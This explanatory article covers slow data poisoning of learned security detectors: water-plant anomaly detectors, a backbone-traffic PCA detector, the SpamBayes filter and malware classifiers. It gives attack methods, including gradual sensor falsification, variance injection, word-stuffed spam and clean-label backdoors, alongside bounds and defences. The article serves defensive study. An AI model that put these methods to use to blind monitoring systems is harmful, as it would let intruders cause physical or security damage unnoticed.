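# Slow data poisoning of learned security models and its effect on automated control systems

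## What are learned security models, and how can their training data be corrupted?

A learned security model is a program that learns from examples, rather than following hand-written rules, to judge whether network traffic, a file or a machine's behaviour is hostile. Spam filters, malware scanners and the intrusion detectors used in factories and utilities often work this way. Data poisoning means corrupting the data such a model learns from so that the trained model makes mistakes. Many of these models keep learning from data collected while they run, so an intruder can influence them through that data without altering the program itself.

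In a water plant, sensors record tank levels, flows and valve positions, and a detector raises an alarm when the readings differ too much from the pattern of earlier records. Because the plant changes over time, engineers retrain the detector on recent records. Suppose an intruder gains control of one level sensor. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, describe an intruder who wants to make a full tank overflow by reporting that its level is very low. A detector trained on uncorrupted records would flag that reading. But if the intruder moves the false readings towards the planned value in small steps, over many rounds of retraining, each new version of the detector may accept slightly lower readings than the last, until the planned value raises no alarm. This is slow poisoning, which some papers call a "boiling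 frog" attack.

### Two ways of learning what is hostile

A classifier learns from examples that people or other programs have labelled by class. The training algorithm receives each example as a list of measured features and looks for a rule that separates the classes. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, described each malicious Android program by 470 numbers, covering features such as the permissions it requests and the system calls it makes. Their classifiers distinguished between families of malware, whereas a phone scanner has to distinguish malware from harmless software, but both learn in the same way.

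An anomaly detector learns from normal data alone. The simplest version, which Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, takes the average of all the training points,

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

and raises an alarm for a new point x when its distance from that average, ‖x − c‖, exceeds a fixed radius r. The radius is the detection threshold. More elaborate detectors replace the average with something richer. Kravchik and colleagues studied autoencoders, neural networks that compress a set of readings and then rebuild it. A network trained on normal operation rebuilds normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the gap between a reading and its reconstruction serves as the distance from normal. Their detector took the largest gap across all sensors at each moment, and raised an alarm only if that gap stayed above the threshold throughout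 a short stretch of time. This spares the operators an alarm at every brief spike.

Industrial plants tend to use anomaly detectors because normal operation is repetitive and easy to record, while examples of attacks are scarce. But training only on normal data leaves these detectors particularly exposed to bad data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that such a detector has no explicit boundary between normal and hostile behaviour. Everything in the training data counts as normal, so if the record of an attack gets in, there is no labelled counter-example to correct the model.

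### The retraining loop

Engineers retrain models because of concept drift, the ordinary change over time in the data a model receives. Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and in a plant it can be severe. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on two public datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. The process had changed so much between the recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data. In malware, much of the drift is deliberate. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise the code until no scanner flags it.

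Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared models trained only once, models retrained on every new batch of samples, and models retrained only when a statistical check found that the data had changed. Retraining after a detected change gave far better accuracy than never retraining, and only slightly worse accuracy than retraining on every batch. They tuned each model on the same samples they used to test it, so the accuracies are upper bounds, but they tuned the models the same way in all three cases, so the comparison should still hold. An operator who stops retraining to keep out poisoned data therefore misses more attacks as the model becomes outdated.

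Each round of retraining passes through several stages, and corruption can enter at more than one of them.

To build a training set, a plant collects sensor readings, a network monitor collects traffic, and a malware company collects files, many of them sent in by strangers. Kravchik and colleagues assume that the operator then filters the data, reusing only what triggered no alarm. This precaution is sensible, but it is also the weak point, because the current model's alarms determine which data the next model is trained on. The filter removes a sudden false reading of the tank level but lets through one that lies just inside the threshold.

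Classifiers also need labels. *Trident* describes the usual practice, in which experts periodically label selected new samples, often those least like the old training data, and add them to the training set. Expert time is expensive, and *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists an alternative for intrusion detectors, in which the model labels new observations itself. This saves labour but removes the independent check that an expert provides. Anomaly detectors usually have no labelling stage and simply treat unflagged data as normal.

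The way a model is retrained affects how it recovers from corrupted data. Some operators rebuild the model from scratch on a training window, the most recent stretch of data. A corrupted record then loses its direct influence once it is too old for the window, although sound records drop out on the same schedule. Other operators adjust the existing model a little with each new batch, so a bad record's effect has no definite end date. Keeping all data forever would dilute new corruption, but Kloft and Laskov note that it also makes it harder for the model to follow legitimate change.

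Before deployment, engineers set the threshold and test the new model, ideally on data they have reason to trust. Ozbek and colleagues kept their calibration and test data clean to isolate the effect of bad training data, but they concede that this may be optimistic. If the training and test data come from the same faulty archive, testing can fail to reveal that the model is corrupted.

### Where a plant gathers and keeps its data

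An industrial control system consists of the sensors, controllers, networks and operator stations that run an industrial process. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic unit of such a system, the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as water level, and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller, often a small specialised computer called a programmable logic controller, compares the measurement with a target value and works out a command. An actuator, such as a pump, valve or switch, carries out the command and changes the process, which the sensor then measures again. The loop repeats at intervals from milliseconds to minutes.

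People supervise the process from an operator station, which displays its state and lets them change the target values. The data historian, a server that stores past readings and machine states, is in the control centre on the same local network. The attack detector is usually in this part of the network too.

The plant gathers its training data at the sensors and stores it in the historian. Ozbek and colleagues list exported files, engineering workstations, alarm logs, operators' annotations and automatic preprocessing as places between the historian and the finished model where errors or tampering can get in. Attack records can also end up in the archive of normal operation by accident, if someone mislabels the hours of an attack or carelessly merges two exports.

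The effects of poisoning depend on where the false data enters. A false reading at the tank's level sensor reaches the controller as well as the detector and the historian, so it can disturb the process on the day it occurs. A change to records stored in the historian does not affect the running process and appears only in the next model trained on them. A smoothly running plant is therefore weak evidence that its stored records are clean. Spare sensors protect against faults but are less effective against attacks. Kravchik and colleagues observe that neighbouring sensors commonly share a location, a level of protection and a supplier, so one adversary may reach them all.

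### Kinds of attack and kinds of error

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy and the standard reference for terminology, divides attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur. Poisoning changes the model during training, while evasion disguises an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. Evasion can be difficult in a plant, because an intruder who controls only a few sensors must produce readings that cause physical harm and still agree with all the readings the intruder does not control. Kravchik and colleagues give this as a reason such an intruder might turn to poisoning.

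A detector can miss an attack (a false negative) or raise a false alarm (a false positive). A missed attack on the water plant may mean an overflowing tank. False alarms can also do harm. Berruz Chungata and colleagues warn that even a fairly low rate of them can lead users to ignore warnings, and Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who deliberately provoke false alarms until the operator switches the system off.

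The NIST taxonomy also separates attacks by how widely the damage spreads. *Availability poisoning* degrades the model on all kinds of input until it is of little use. *Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answer on a small number of chosen cases. *Backdoor poisoning* causes errors only when an input contains a particular pattern, so the attacker needs influence over both the training data and the later input. A backdoored malware scanner would classify ordinary files correctly but mark any malicious file containing the pattern as safe.

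Slow poisoning of a plant detector is hard to classify under this scheme. Vassilev and colleagues list it as an availability attack, although they describe its effect as real attacks going undetected. Kloft and Laskov follow an older taxonomy that divides attacks by the kind of error they cause. Attacks that cause the detector to miss other attacks violate *integrity*, and those that cause false alarms violate *availability*. Kloft and Laskov classify their own slow poisoning as an integrity attack.

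According to Vassilev and colleagues, availability poisoning is usually detectable from standard performance metrics such as overall accuracy, because it lowers them sharply. The adversary described by Kravchik and colleagues must let one planned attack through without causing alarms on normal data, so overall accuracy might hardly change. This looks more like targeted poisoning under NIST's definitions, and a defender who relied on the availability label could end up monitoring the wrong metric.

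### What studies assume about the adversary

Whether poisoning succeeds in an experiment depends heavily on what the experimenters assume the attacker knows and can do. The NIST taxonomy distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about them and can at most submit inputs and observe the model's outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box assumptions are strong, but they test the worst case. Kloft and Laskov defend them with a principle from cryptography, that the strength of a security tool must not depend on keeping its workings secret.

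The attacker's access to the data matters just as much. Kloft and Laskov distinguish between attackers who can *append*, by sending new data that the system will collect, and those who can *write*, by changing stored records. Anyone who can send traffic to a monitored web server can append to its data, but writing requires an insider or a break-in at the archive. The corrupted level sensor in the water plant is closer to appending, because the intruder falsifies part of each new record but leaves the existing history intact, so it can still be used to check new data.

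| Study | Knowledge | Access to training data | Share influenced | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kloft and Laskov | The algorithm, the training data and the current model | Adds new records, cannot change stored ones | All traffic in one analysis, a limited fraction in another | Many updates, as often as one per record |
| Kravchik and colleagues | Everything, including how often retraining occurs | Falsifies new readings from one or more sensors | The chosen sensors, with no fixed percentage of records | Repeated retraining |
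| Ozbek and colleagues | The features and the general design of the detector | Adds attack records or alters normal ones | 1, 3, 5 or 10% of the clean training pool | A single training run |

The same poisoning percentage can describe different shares of the training data. When Ozbek and colleagues add attack records equal to 10% of the clean pool, those records make up about 9.1% of the enlarged pool, but when they alter 10% of the existing records, the share is 10%. Their experiment covers a single contaminated training run, so it shows how fragile different detectors are and is only indirectly relevant to slow poisoning.

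Time is the easiest assumption for a study to leave vague. Six months of poisoning covers two rounds for a detector retrained every quarter, about 180 for one retrained daily, and far more for one that updates after every record. Even within one study, rounds can cover very different lengths of time. Berruz Chungata and colleagues divided each malware family's samples, in date order, into batches of 50. The adware family Airpush filled 155 batches in a little over ten years, or one every 24 days on average, while the Trojan family Agent took more than twelve years to fill 56, or one every 81 days.

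A "long period" must therefore be measured in both retraining rounds and calendar time. The number of rounds determines how many small steps an adversary can add together, since each new model resets what counts as normal. Calendar time determines how long the adversary must keep access without being discovered, and how much ordinary drift, such as a change of season or a replaced pump, occurs in the meantime. The length of the training window links the two measures because it affects how many rounds use each record. With weekly retraining on the latest twelve weeks of data, a single corrupted record helps train twelve successive versions of the model before it drops out.

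## Why can slow corruption succeed where a sudden change would be noticed?

An anomaly detector that retrains on accepted records compares each new record with its current model, not the original. The detection threshold therefore blocks a sudden change but does not limit how far many small changes can shift the model over time.

The averaging detector from the previous section, with its fixed radius r, is simple enough to show how far such steps can move the average in total. Kloft and Laskov measure the damage by the displacement D, which is the distance the average has moved towards the record the adversary wants accepted, divided by r. If that record starts four radii from the average, it lies three radii beyond the threshold, and the detector will accept it once D reaches 3.

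Suppose the detector averages 1,000 readings of a tank level and accepts any new reading within a radius of 10 centimetres of that average. One accepted reading moves the average by at most a thousandth of the radius, or 0.1 millimetres, which no operator would notice. But the range of accepted readings moves with the average, so the next false reading can go that much further. A reading 40 centimetres too low would raise an alarm on the first day but might not after several thousand such steps.

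### Long memory and short memory

The number of steps depends on whether the detector forgets. If it keeps every record forever, each new one counts for less than the last. Starting from n clean records, the kth hostile record makes up only 1/(n + k) of the average and can add at most that amount to D. Summing these contributions over i hostile records gives

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The adversary therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) records, which grows exponentially with the distance D to cover. Nelson and Joseph published this kind of result in 2006. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (2019), Joseph, Nelson and colleagues trace the first analysis of the detector to that paper and to Nelson's 2005 work.

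Because such a detector is slow to follow legitimate change, Kloft and Laskov went on to analyse one whose memory stays fixed at n records. Each hostile record can then add 1/n to D however long the attack has been running, and in the worst case

D = i/n.

For a detector with n = 1,000, the two formulas give these minimum numbers of hostile records:

| Displacement needed (radii) | Unlimited memory | Fixed memory |
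|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

Unlimited memory does little to protect a detector when the attacker's target is close to the threshold, though it helps a great deal when the target is distant. The real web attacks that Kloft and Laskov examined were all close, lying less than 0.18 radii beyond the threshold.

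The formula D = i/n is exact for a detector that makes room for a new record by reducing the weight of all past records equally. Discarding a random record gives the same result on average. Discarding the oldest record is no safer, because the clean records that hold the average in place are the first to go. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a detector that discards the stored record most similar to the new one, to preserve variety. Displacement still grew linearly, and it grew faster as the number of measured features rose, until this detector did worse than the simple one.

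Both formulas assume an update after every record. When an operator collects data first and retrains in rounds, there is a further limit of one radius on how far each retraining can move the detector, because the newly accepted records all lie within one radius of the old average, and so does their own average. Moving the detector three radii therefore takes at least three retrainings, or nine months on a quarterly schedule and three days on a daily one.

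### When the adversary supplies only part of the data

So far every new record has been hostile. Usually honest data keeps arriving too, and it pulls the average back. If the adversary supplies a fraction v of the records, hostile data pushes D up by an average of v/n per record, while honest data pulls it down by (1 − v)D/n. The pull strengthens as the average moves away, and the two forces balance when

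D = v/(1 − v).

The attacker's share of the data limits the expected displacement. A share of 5% caps it at about 0.05 radii, 20% at 0.25 and 50% at 1. An attacker whose target requires a displacement of 3 radii must supply at least 75% of the data.

With n = 1,000 and a 5% share, the average covers about 94% of the distance to its cap within 3,000 records, counting both honest and hostile ones, so an adversary who continues for another year gains almost nothing. More time helps an adversary who controls all the data, but one with a small fixed share is limited by that share. The cap applies to the expected displacement, so a single run can drift somewhat above it, though Kloft and Laskov prove that these fluctuations shrink as memory grows.

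The cap suits a web server, where the adversary's requests mix with everyone else's, but not the falsified level sensor in the water plant. There the intruder alters the level reading in every record, so 100% of the readings for that measurement are false and no genuine ones pull the average back. A defender who counts hostile records as a percentage of all records could easily overlook this. Any protection has to come from the other sensors, whose genuine readings may become inconsistent with the false ones.

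### Halting the updates when false alarms rise

The cap also depends on the detector continuing to accept all honest records, which it stops doing during a successful attack. As the average moves, honest records on the side it is moving away from fall outside the radius. The detector flags them and leaves them out of its training data, so they no longer pull the average back. The hostile share of the accepted data then rises, and the average moves faster.

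These rejected records are also a warning, because each of them is a false alarm. Kloft and Laskov propose stopping the updates and restoring a safe earlier state whenever the proportion of honest records that the detector rejects exceeds a limit α. Under that rule the expected displacement stays below

(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

With α at 0.5%, the caps for shares of 5%, 20% and 50% become about 0.058, 0.256 and 1.01 radii. These caps are slightly looser than the earlier ones, but they no longer depend on the detector accepting every honest record. The proof requires honest data to be spread symmetrically around the original average along the direction of attack.

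If the operator sets α too low, the detector almost never updates, and if α is too high, an attack can finish before the limit takes effect. The operator also has to measure false alarms reliably, which requires knowing that the flagged records were honest. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, and only then training on it. Ordinary drift also raises false alarms, so the rule will sometimes stop updates when they are most needed.

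### The test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on a random sample of 2,950 web requests, drawn from 145,069 recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. They also used 69 examples of 20 known attacks on web software. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, computed the average of 1,000 normal requests, and set the radius around that average so that 0.1% of normal requests would raise an alarm.

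The 20 attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the threshold. By the formula, an adversary would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. Simulations of the nearest and farthest attacks came close to these predictions:

| Attack | Predicted share needed | Share that failed | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the threshold | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
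| Farthest from the threshold | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

When the adversary controlled all new data, every attack succeeded after replacing between 2% and 35% of a 250-request training set. The average moved at only about half the theoretical speed, partly because each hostile record had to be a valid web request. The worst-case formulas therefore overstate what this adversary could do, which is safer for a defender than understating it.

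The required shares are more reassuring for a busy site than for a quiet one, because an attacker must generate more traffic to reach them. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating so much traffic on a highly visible site would be prohibitively expensive. But the institute's own server received about 14,500 requests a day, and at that volume even the largest share amounts to fewer than 3,000 extra requests a day.

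The false-alarm limit looked workable in the same tests. Kloft and Laskov judged 0.5% high enough to avoid interrupting normal operation, but they measured the rate on only 500 clean requests, so the limit fell between two and three rejected requests. An operator would want a much larger sample. The simulations also drew honest traffic repeatedly from one fixed pool, so that traffic did not drift over time. The results confirm the calculated bounds but provide little evidence of how the system would perform over months on a changing network.

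### Adapting to change and resisting corruption

The same arithmetic applies to legitimate changes. Suppose engineers replace a pump and the normal tank level settles half a radius lower. A detector with a fixed memory of 1,000 records adjusts by about 63% of that distance after 1,000 new records and 95% after 3,000. A detector that has kept 100,000 records adjusts by only about 1% after the first 1,000 new ones. It would resist a falsified sensor equally well, because the update treats readings the same way whether a falsified sensor or a replaced pump changed them.

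Kloft and Laskov recommend a large memory as a compromise. Doubling n doubles both the number of records an adversary in full control must supply and the time the detector takes to follow a real change. The cap v/(1 − v) does not depend on n. A longer training window therefore gives defenders more time to discover an intruder, but it does not reduce what a patient intruder with a given share can eventually achieve.

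Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study the same conflict for a much wider class of models. In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, and no longer has the old ones when a new one arrives. To limit forgetting, many methods choose the new parameters w by minimising

(error on the new task) + ½‖w − w_old‖²,

where the second term penalises movement away from the previous model. The designer can weight this penalty differently for different parameters. A heavy penalty keeps poison out and also keeps new knowledge out.

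Hu and Duan study whether the model's excess error, its error beyond that of the best possible model, shrinks to zero as tasks accumulate. That depends on how often the adversary attacks, how large each corruption is, and whether the corruptions push in a consistent direction or average out to zero.

| Tasks poisoned | Size of each corruption | Consistent push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee |
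| A constant share | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee |
| A fixed number, however many tasks follow | Unbounded | Yes or no | Error shrinks to zero with a check on successive updates |
| A constant share | Bounded | No | Error shrinks to zero |

Slow poisoning proceeds in small, persistent steps in the same direction. Hu and Duan explain that there is no guarantee against such corruption because it is statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate change in the tasks, so a penalty strong enough to block the corruption also blocks the legitimate change.

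This theorem is compatible with the cap on the averaging detector, though it sounds bleaker. An adversary with a permanent 5% share keeps the average about 0.05 radii from its correct position, so the error never shrinks to zero. The attack still fails if its target is further away than that. The theorem rules out perfect recovery but doesn't determine how much damage remains. It is also a worst-case result, proved by showing that there are problems on which every method of this type fails.

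Hu and Duan's experiments suggest that storing clean examples can limit the damage from steady poisoning. They divided image collections into 100 tasks and poisoned 10 of them in a consistent direction. A method that stores old examples and mixes them into later training held up better than a standard penalty method, because the stored clean images limited how far the model drifted. When poisoning was frequent and random in direction, the penalty method did better.

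### Where the bounds fail for neural networks

The averaging detector's guarantees depend on several properties that neural networks lack.

Changing one record can move an average of n records by at most r/n, where r is the range of values a record can take. No comparably simple limit exists for a neural network, which passes over its training data many times and adjusts thousands or millions of parameters.

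The bounds also assume a fixed way of measuring distance. Kloft and Laskov extend them to kernels, transformations that give the averaging detector curved boundaries around normal data, but the transformation has to stay the same. An autoencoder learns an internal description of the data, so retraining changes which points it treats as close together. An adversary might then change how the model treats one region while the rest looks unchanged, which isn't possible with an averaging detector.

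Kloft and Laskov deliberately keep the threshold radius r fixed, and they warn that updating it automatically would expose it to poisoning as well. Reconstruction errors change in scale each time a network is retrained, so engineers often have to set a new threshold. If they set it using corrupted data, the accepted range can widen at the same time as the model shifts.

The bounds also assume that the first model comes from clean data and that honest records keep coming from one unchanging source. Both assumptions are doubtful for any detector, and in a plant, seasons, wear and maintenance regularly violate the second. But assuming that the adversary knows the whole model makes the bounds more cautious, since a less informed adversary would do no better.

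Models with more parameters can be easier to poison. In the averaging detector with equal forgetting, the number of measured features does not affect the displacement. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, finds that size does matter for linear and logistic regression, two simple models that weigh up features to make a prediction. Even with training designed to resist outliers, an adversary can manipulate such a model arbitrarily once it has at least 169H²/P² parameters, where H is the number of honest records and P the number of poisoned ones. This threshold is about 61,000 parameters when 5% of the records are poisoned, and about 1.7 million when 1% are. The proof assumes randomly scattered honest data, so these figures do not predict the threshold for a particular detector, but many neural networks have more parameters than either figure.

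Longer training may add to the problem. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyzes the long initial training of large models and finds that the influence of a fixed share of poisoned data grows as a power of training time. In the averaging detector, by contrast, the influence of a fixed share soon reaches a cap. The paper uses a simplified, linear model of training and does not cover detectors that filter their own data, but it gives a reason not to assume that other detectors have the same cap.

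### Smooth movement and sudden failure

A model's accuracy may change abruptly even when the model itself changes gradually. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) studies this in a standard theoretical setup where one model, the teacher, supplies correct labels and another, the student, learns from them batch by batch. An attacker alters the labels before they reach the student, to pull it towards a false target. The attacker incurs a penalty C for altering labels, and the attack strength is 1/C.

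For a simple linear model and very large batches, the student settles at a fraction

d = 1/(C + 1)

of the way from the teacher to the target. This fraction rises smoothly with attack strength. Now let the target be the exact opposite of the teacher, so that it gives the wrong answer every time. As long as the student is less than halfway there, its outputs shrink but keep the correct sign, and it classifies everything correctly. Past the halfway point every sign flips. At a strength of 0.9 the student has gone 47% of the way and its accuracy is still 100%. Just above a strength of 1, its accuracy is zero.

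An operator who watched only accuracy would think the model was healthy until just before it failed. Measuring how far the parameters had moved would have revealed the change much earlier. In one of Hu and Duan's image experiments, accuracy similarly stayed deceptively stable under attack, while a score computed from successive updates rose sharply at each poisoned task.

With smaller batches, average accuracy drops less abruptly, but the student also moves further. At a strength of 1, the student moves 50% of the way with very large batches and 75% when it updates after every example. This difference disappears if the attacker can tailor the change to each label. Clean data is a more dependable defence. If the attacker can change only a fifth of the labels in each large batch, the critical strength is five times as high, at least for an attacker who does not compensate for the clean labels.

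Margiotta and colleagues found the same sharp drop when they trained four kinds of image classifier, three of them neural networks, to tell handwritten ones from sevens or cats from dogs. In their simulations, attacks planned only one step ahead did almost as well as attacks with full knowledge of the future data, so an unpredictable data stream gives a defender little protection. The study covers attacks that alter labels, so it is more relevant to spam and malware classifiers than to plant detectors trained without labels. It also assumes that the examples are independent and that the learner has no defences.

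Overall accuracy is an even weaker guide when the adversary cares about a single case. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) considers an adversary who knows which input the model will face and corrupts a fraction η of the training data to force a mistake on it. Even with the best learning method, the worst-case additional error grows roughly with √(dη), where d measures the model's complexity. Reducing the corrupted fraction by a factor of 100 therefore reduces that error only by a factor of about 10.

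Most theory on data poisoning assumes that the corrupted data is fixed before training starts, so its guarantees do not necessarily hold against a slow attacker who can watch each new model and adjust. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies this adaptive case and computes certified limits on the damage for models that update with every record.

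## What have experiments on network, spam and malware detectors found?

The best-known early experiments on slow poisoning used a detector for internet backbone traffic. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues corrupted the detector's training data and then built a more robust replacement. Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) describes the same work at length. The traffic dates from 2004, so the exact percentages are out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it compares corruption within a single week with corruption spread over many weeks.

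### Missed attacks on a backbone network

Abilene, a US research network, had 12 hubs and therefore 144 possible routes from an entry hub to an exit hub. The detector received only the total traffic volume on each link every five minutes, not the volume on each route.

Most of this traffic rises and falls together over the day and the week, so a few shared patterns account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, finds these patterns by identifying the directions in which past measurements vary most. The detector uses the four strongest patterns to rebuild each new measurement. It raises an alarm when ‖r‖² exceeds the detection threshold, where r is the part of the measurement that the patterns cannot rebuild. A denial-of-service attack, which floods one route with traffic, does not fit the usual patterns and so leaves a large r.

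An adversary who controls one hub can send irregular extra traffic along a route before flooding it. After retraining, the detector treats variation along that route as normal, so the later flood leaves a smaller residual r. PCA is sensitive to this because it measures variation by squared distance, which gives a few large deviations a lot of weight.

Nelson trained the detector on one week of traffic, then simulated a flood on every route in every five-minute slot of the following week, about 290,000 floods in all. The uncorrupted detector worked best on these two weeks.

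| Corruption of the training data | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| One week, 10% extra traffic, adversary observes one link | 28% |
| One week, 10% extra traffic, adversary observes the whole network | 38% |
| Three weeks, traffic growing 5% a week | 50% |
| Three weeks, traffic growing 15% a week | over 70% |

Nelson considers the adversary who observes the whole network unrealistic, so 28% is the more useful figure for a single week. Moving the threshold would not have repaired the damage, because with 20% extra traffic the detector was close to random guessing at any threshold. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had already ruled out another simple remedy, keeping more than four patterns, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008).

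In the multi-week tests, the detector retrained every week on the previous week's data, after discarding any time slot it had flagged. It rejected only about 5% of the adversary's traffic when that traffic grew by 1, 2 or 5% a week. At 15% a week it rejected much more at first, but after about a month the corrupted detector let through as much as it did under the slower schedules.

Reaching a 50% miss rate within one week required an immediate traffic increase of about 18%. Nelson contrasts this with 5% weekly growth, which achieved the same result in three weeks. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, so the slower attack needed almost as large a total increase. Its main advantage was that no single week looked unusual. A defender therefore has a better chance of noticing it by comparing this week's traffic with last month's than with last week's.

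The multi-week figures come from simulated traffic with no long-term drift. Nelson used simulated traffic because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector often performed badly from one week to the next, even without an adversary. The simulation shows that slow poisoning can work against a detector in ideal conditions, but not how easily the corruption would be noticed among the ordinary failures of a detector on a changing network.

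### ANTIDOTE and its costs

ANTIDOTE, the replacement detector, also looks for the main patterns in the traffic, but it measures variation in a way that extreme values cannot easily distort. In place of the variance it uses the median absolute deviation,

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|.

For the five values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. If the last value changes from 6 to 60, the variance rises to about 512 but the MAD stays at 1. An adversary would have to corrupt half the values to make the MAD arbitrarily large.

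ANTIDOTE also calculates its threshold from medians. The original formula assumed that the leftover parts of normal traffic followed a bell curve, but they included many more extreme values than that. When Nelson combined this formula with the new way of finding patterns, the threshold was far too low, and the detector would have flagged too much normal traffic. A defender who makes the model robust may therefore also have to replace the threshold rule.

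At every level of single-week corruption, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original detector. It did better on most routes, and both detectors performed very well on the few where the original did better. The difference was larger when the corruption continued for many weeks. After ten weeks of 2% growth, the original missed more than 50% of floods, while ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20%. Under faster schedules, ANTIDOTE's miss rate peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because the detector excluded most of the growing traffic from later training as abnormal. Under the two slowest schedules it rejected only about 9%, and its miss rate rose slowly before seeming to level off.

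On clean data, ANTIDOTE was slightly worse than the original at separating floods from normal traffic, but with 5% extra traffic it was already better. The estimate of false alarms is less certain than the estimate of missed floods, because nobody knew which time slots in the real traffic contained anomalies. Nelson counted slots as normal only if they were close to a smoothed version of the traffic, which probably left out some of the harder cases.

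The adversary in these tests had also prepared for PCA, the original detector. The scheme that did the most damage to PCA did the least to ANTIDOTE, and Nelson leaves open how ANTIDOTE would perform against corruption designed for it. The halved miss rate was therefore measured against an adversary who did not know that the defender had changed detectors.

### A spam filter that loses its users' trust

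An adversary may aim to cause false alarms. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues published a study of this in SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from each user's mail. Nelson later repeated and extended the study. If a filter puts enough legitimate messages in the spam folder, its user has to look through that folder or switch the filter off, and sees the spam either way.

SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it has appeared in each kind of mail. Leaving aside a correction for rare words, the score is

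s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. The filter combines the scores of the most telling words in a message into a total between 0 and 1. By default it delivers messages that score up to 0.15, treats those above 0.9 as spam and marks the rest "unsure". Each word's score depends only on that word's own record, so a few training messages can change the score of a word that the filter has seldom seen.

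The adversary in the study sends spam containing many ordinary words. The user correctly labels it as spam, and when the filter retrains, it begins to treat those words as signs of spam. Checking the labels does not help because every label is correct.

Nelson started with 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 hostile ones, about 1% of the total. The filter then misjudged between 18% and 37% of legitimate mail, depending on which word list the adversary used. An idealised adversary who could include every possible word raised this to 96%. The 1% understates the adversary's share of the data, because the filter learns from words and the hostile messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained between 1.8 and 7 times as many words as the whole original training set.

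A narrower attack was aimed at one expected message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. If the adversary could guess half the words in it, adding 1% hostile mail made the filter mark the message as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. In a third experiment, the user mislabelled the adversary's mail as legitimate. The filter then let through or marked as unsure more than 80% of the spam the adversary sent later, compared with about 10% before.

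Nelson also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which trains the filter with and without each candidate training message and compares the results on mail whose labels are known. It discards messages that cause an unusually large drop in accuracy.

| | Result with the defence |
|---|---|
| Broad attack | Rejected every hostile message |
| Attack on one expected message | Rejected 7 to 25% of hostile messages |
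| Ordinary mail wrongly rejected from training | About 3% |
| Legitimate mail correctly delivered, no attack | Fell from 97% to 95% |
| Spam correctly caught, no attack | Rose from 80% to 87% |

The defence worked against broad damage because such damage appears in almost any sample of test mail. It mostly failed against the narrow attack because the test mail rarely resembled the one message at risk. It also judges each new message separately, so it is poorly suited to slow poisoning, where each addition may have too small an effect to measure. Nelson warns that it may also make the filter less able to adapt, by rejecting a new type of spam as training data because it looks unlike anything the filter has learned.

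### Where malware samples and labels come from

A malware classifier depends much more on files from strangers than a spam filter does, since a spam filter learns from one user's or one organisation's mail. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) notes that developers often gather malware from web repositories and from honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attacks, which lets outsiders add to the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes a similar route through threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone can upload a file and there are too many for analysts to examine each one closely.

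Labels often come from other security products. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, a study from the US company Peraton Labs, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) labelled Android apps using VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus programs. They counted an app as harmless if no program flagged it and as malicious if at least four did.

Combining verdicts from several antivirus engines protects against the mistakes of any one of them, but it does not stop a *clean-label* attack, in which the adversary adds an unusual combination of features to harmless programs and submits them. Analysts and antivirus engines correctly label these programs harmless. After the detector is retrained on them, the combination may work as a backdoor, which the adversary has planted without breaking into any system.

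### How much of a backdoor's success is due to poisoning?

Yudin and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind in an Android malware classifier and in a detector for traffic between infected computers and their controllers. Yang and colleagues did the same with classifiers for Windows and Android programs. Both teams poisoned each model in a single training run, so their results measure how few records a backdoor needs and provide only indirect evidence about slow poisoning.

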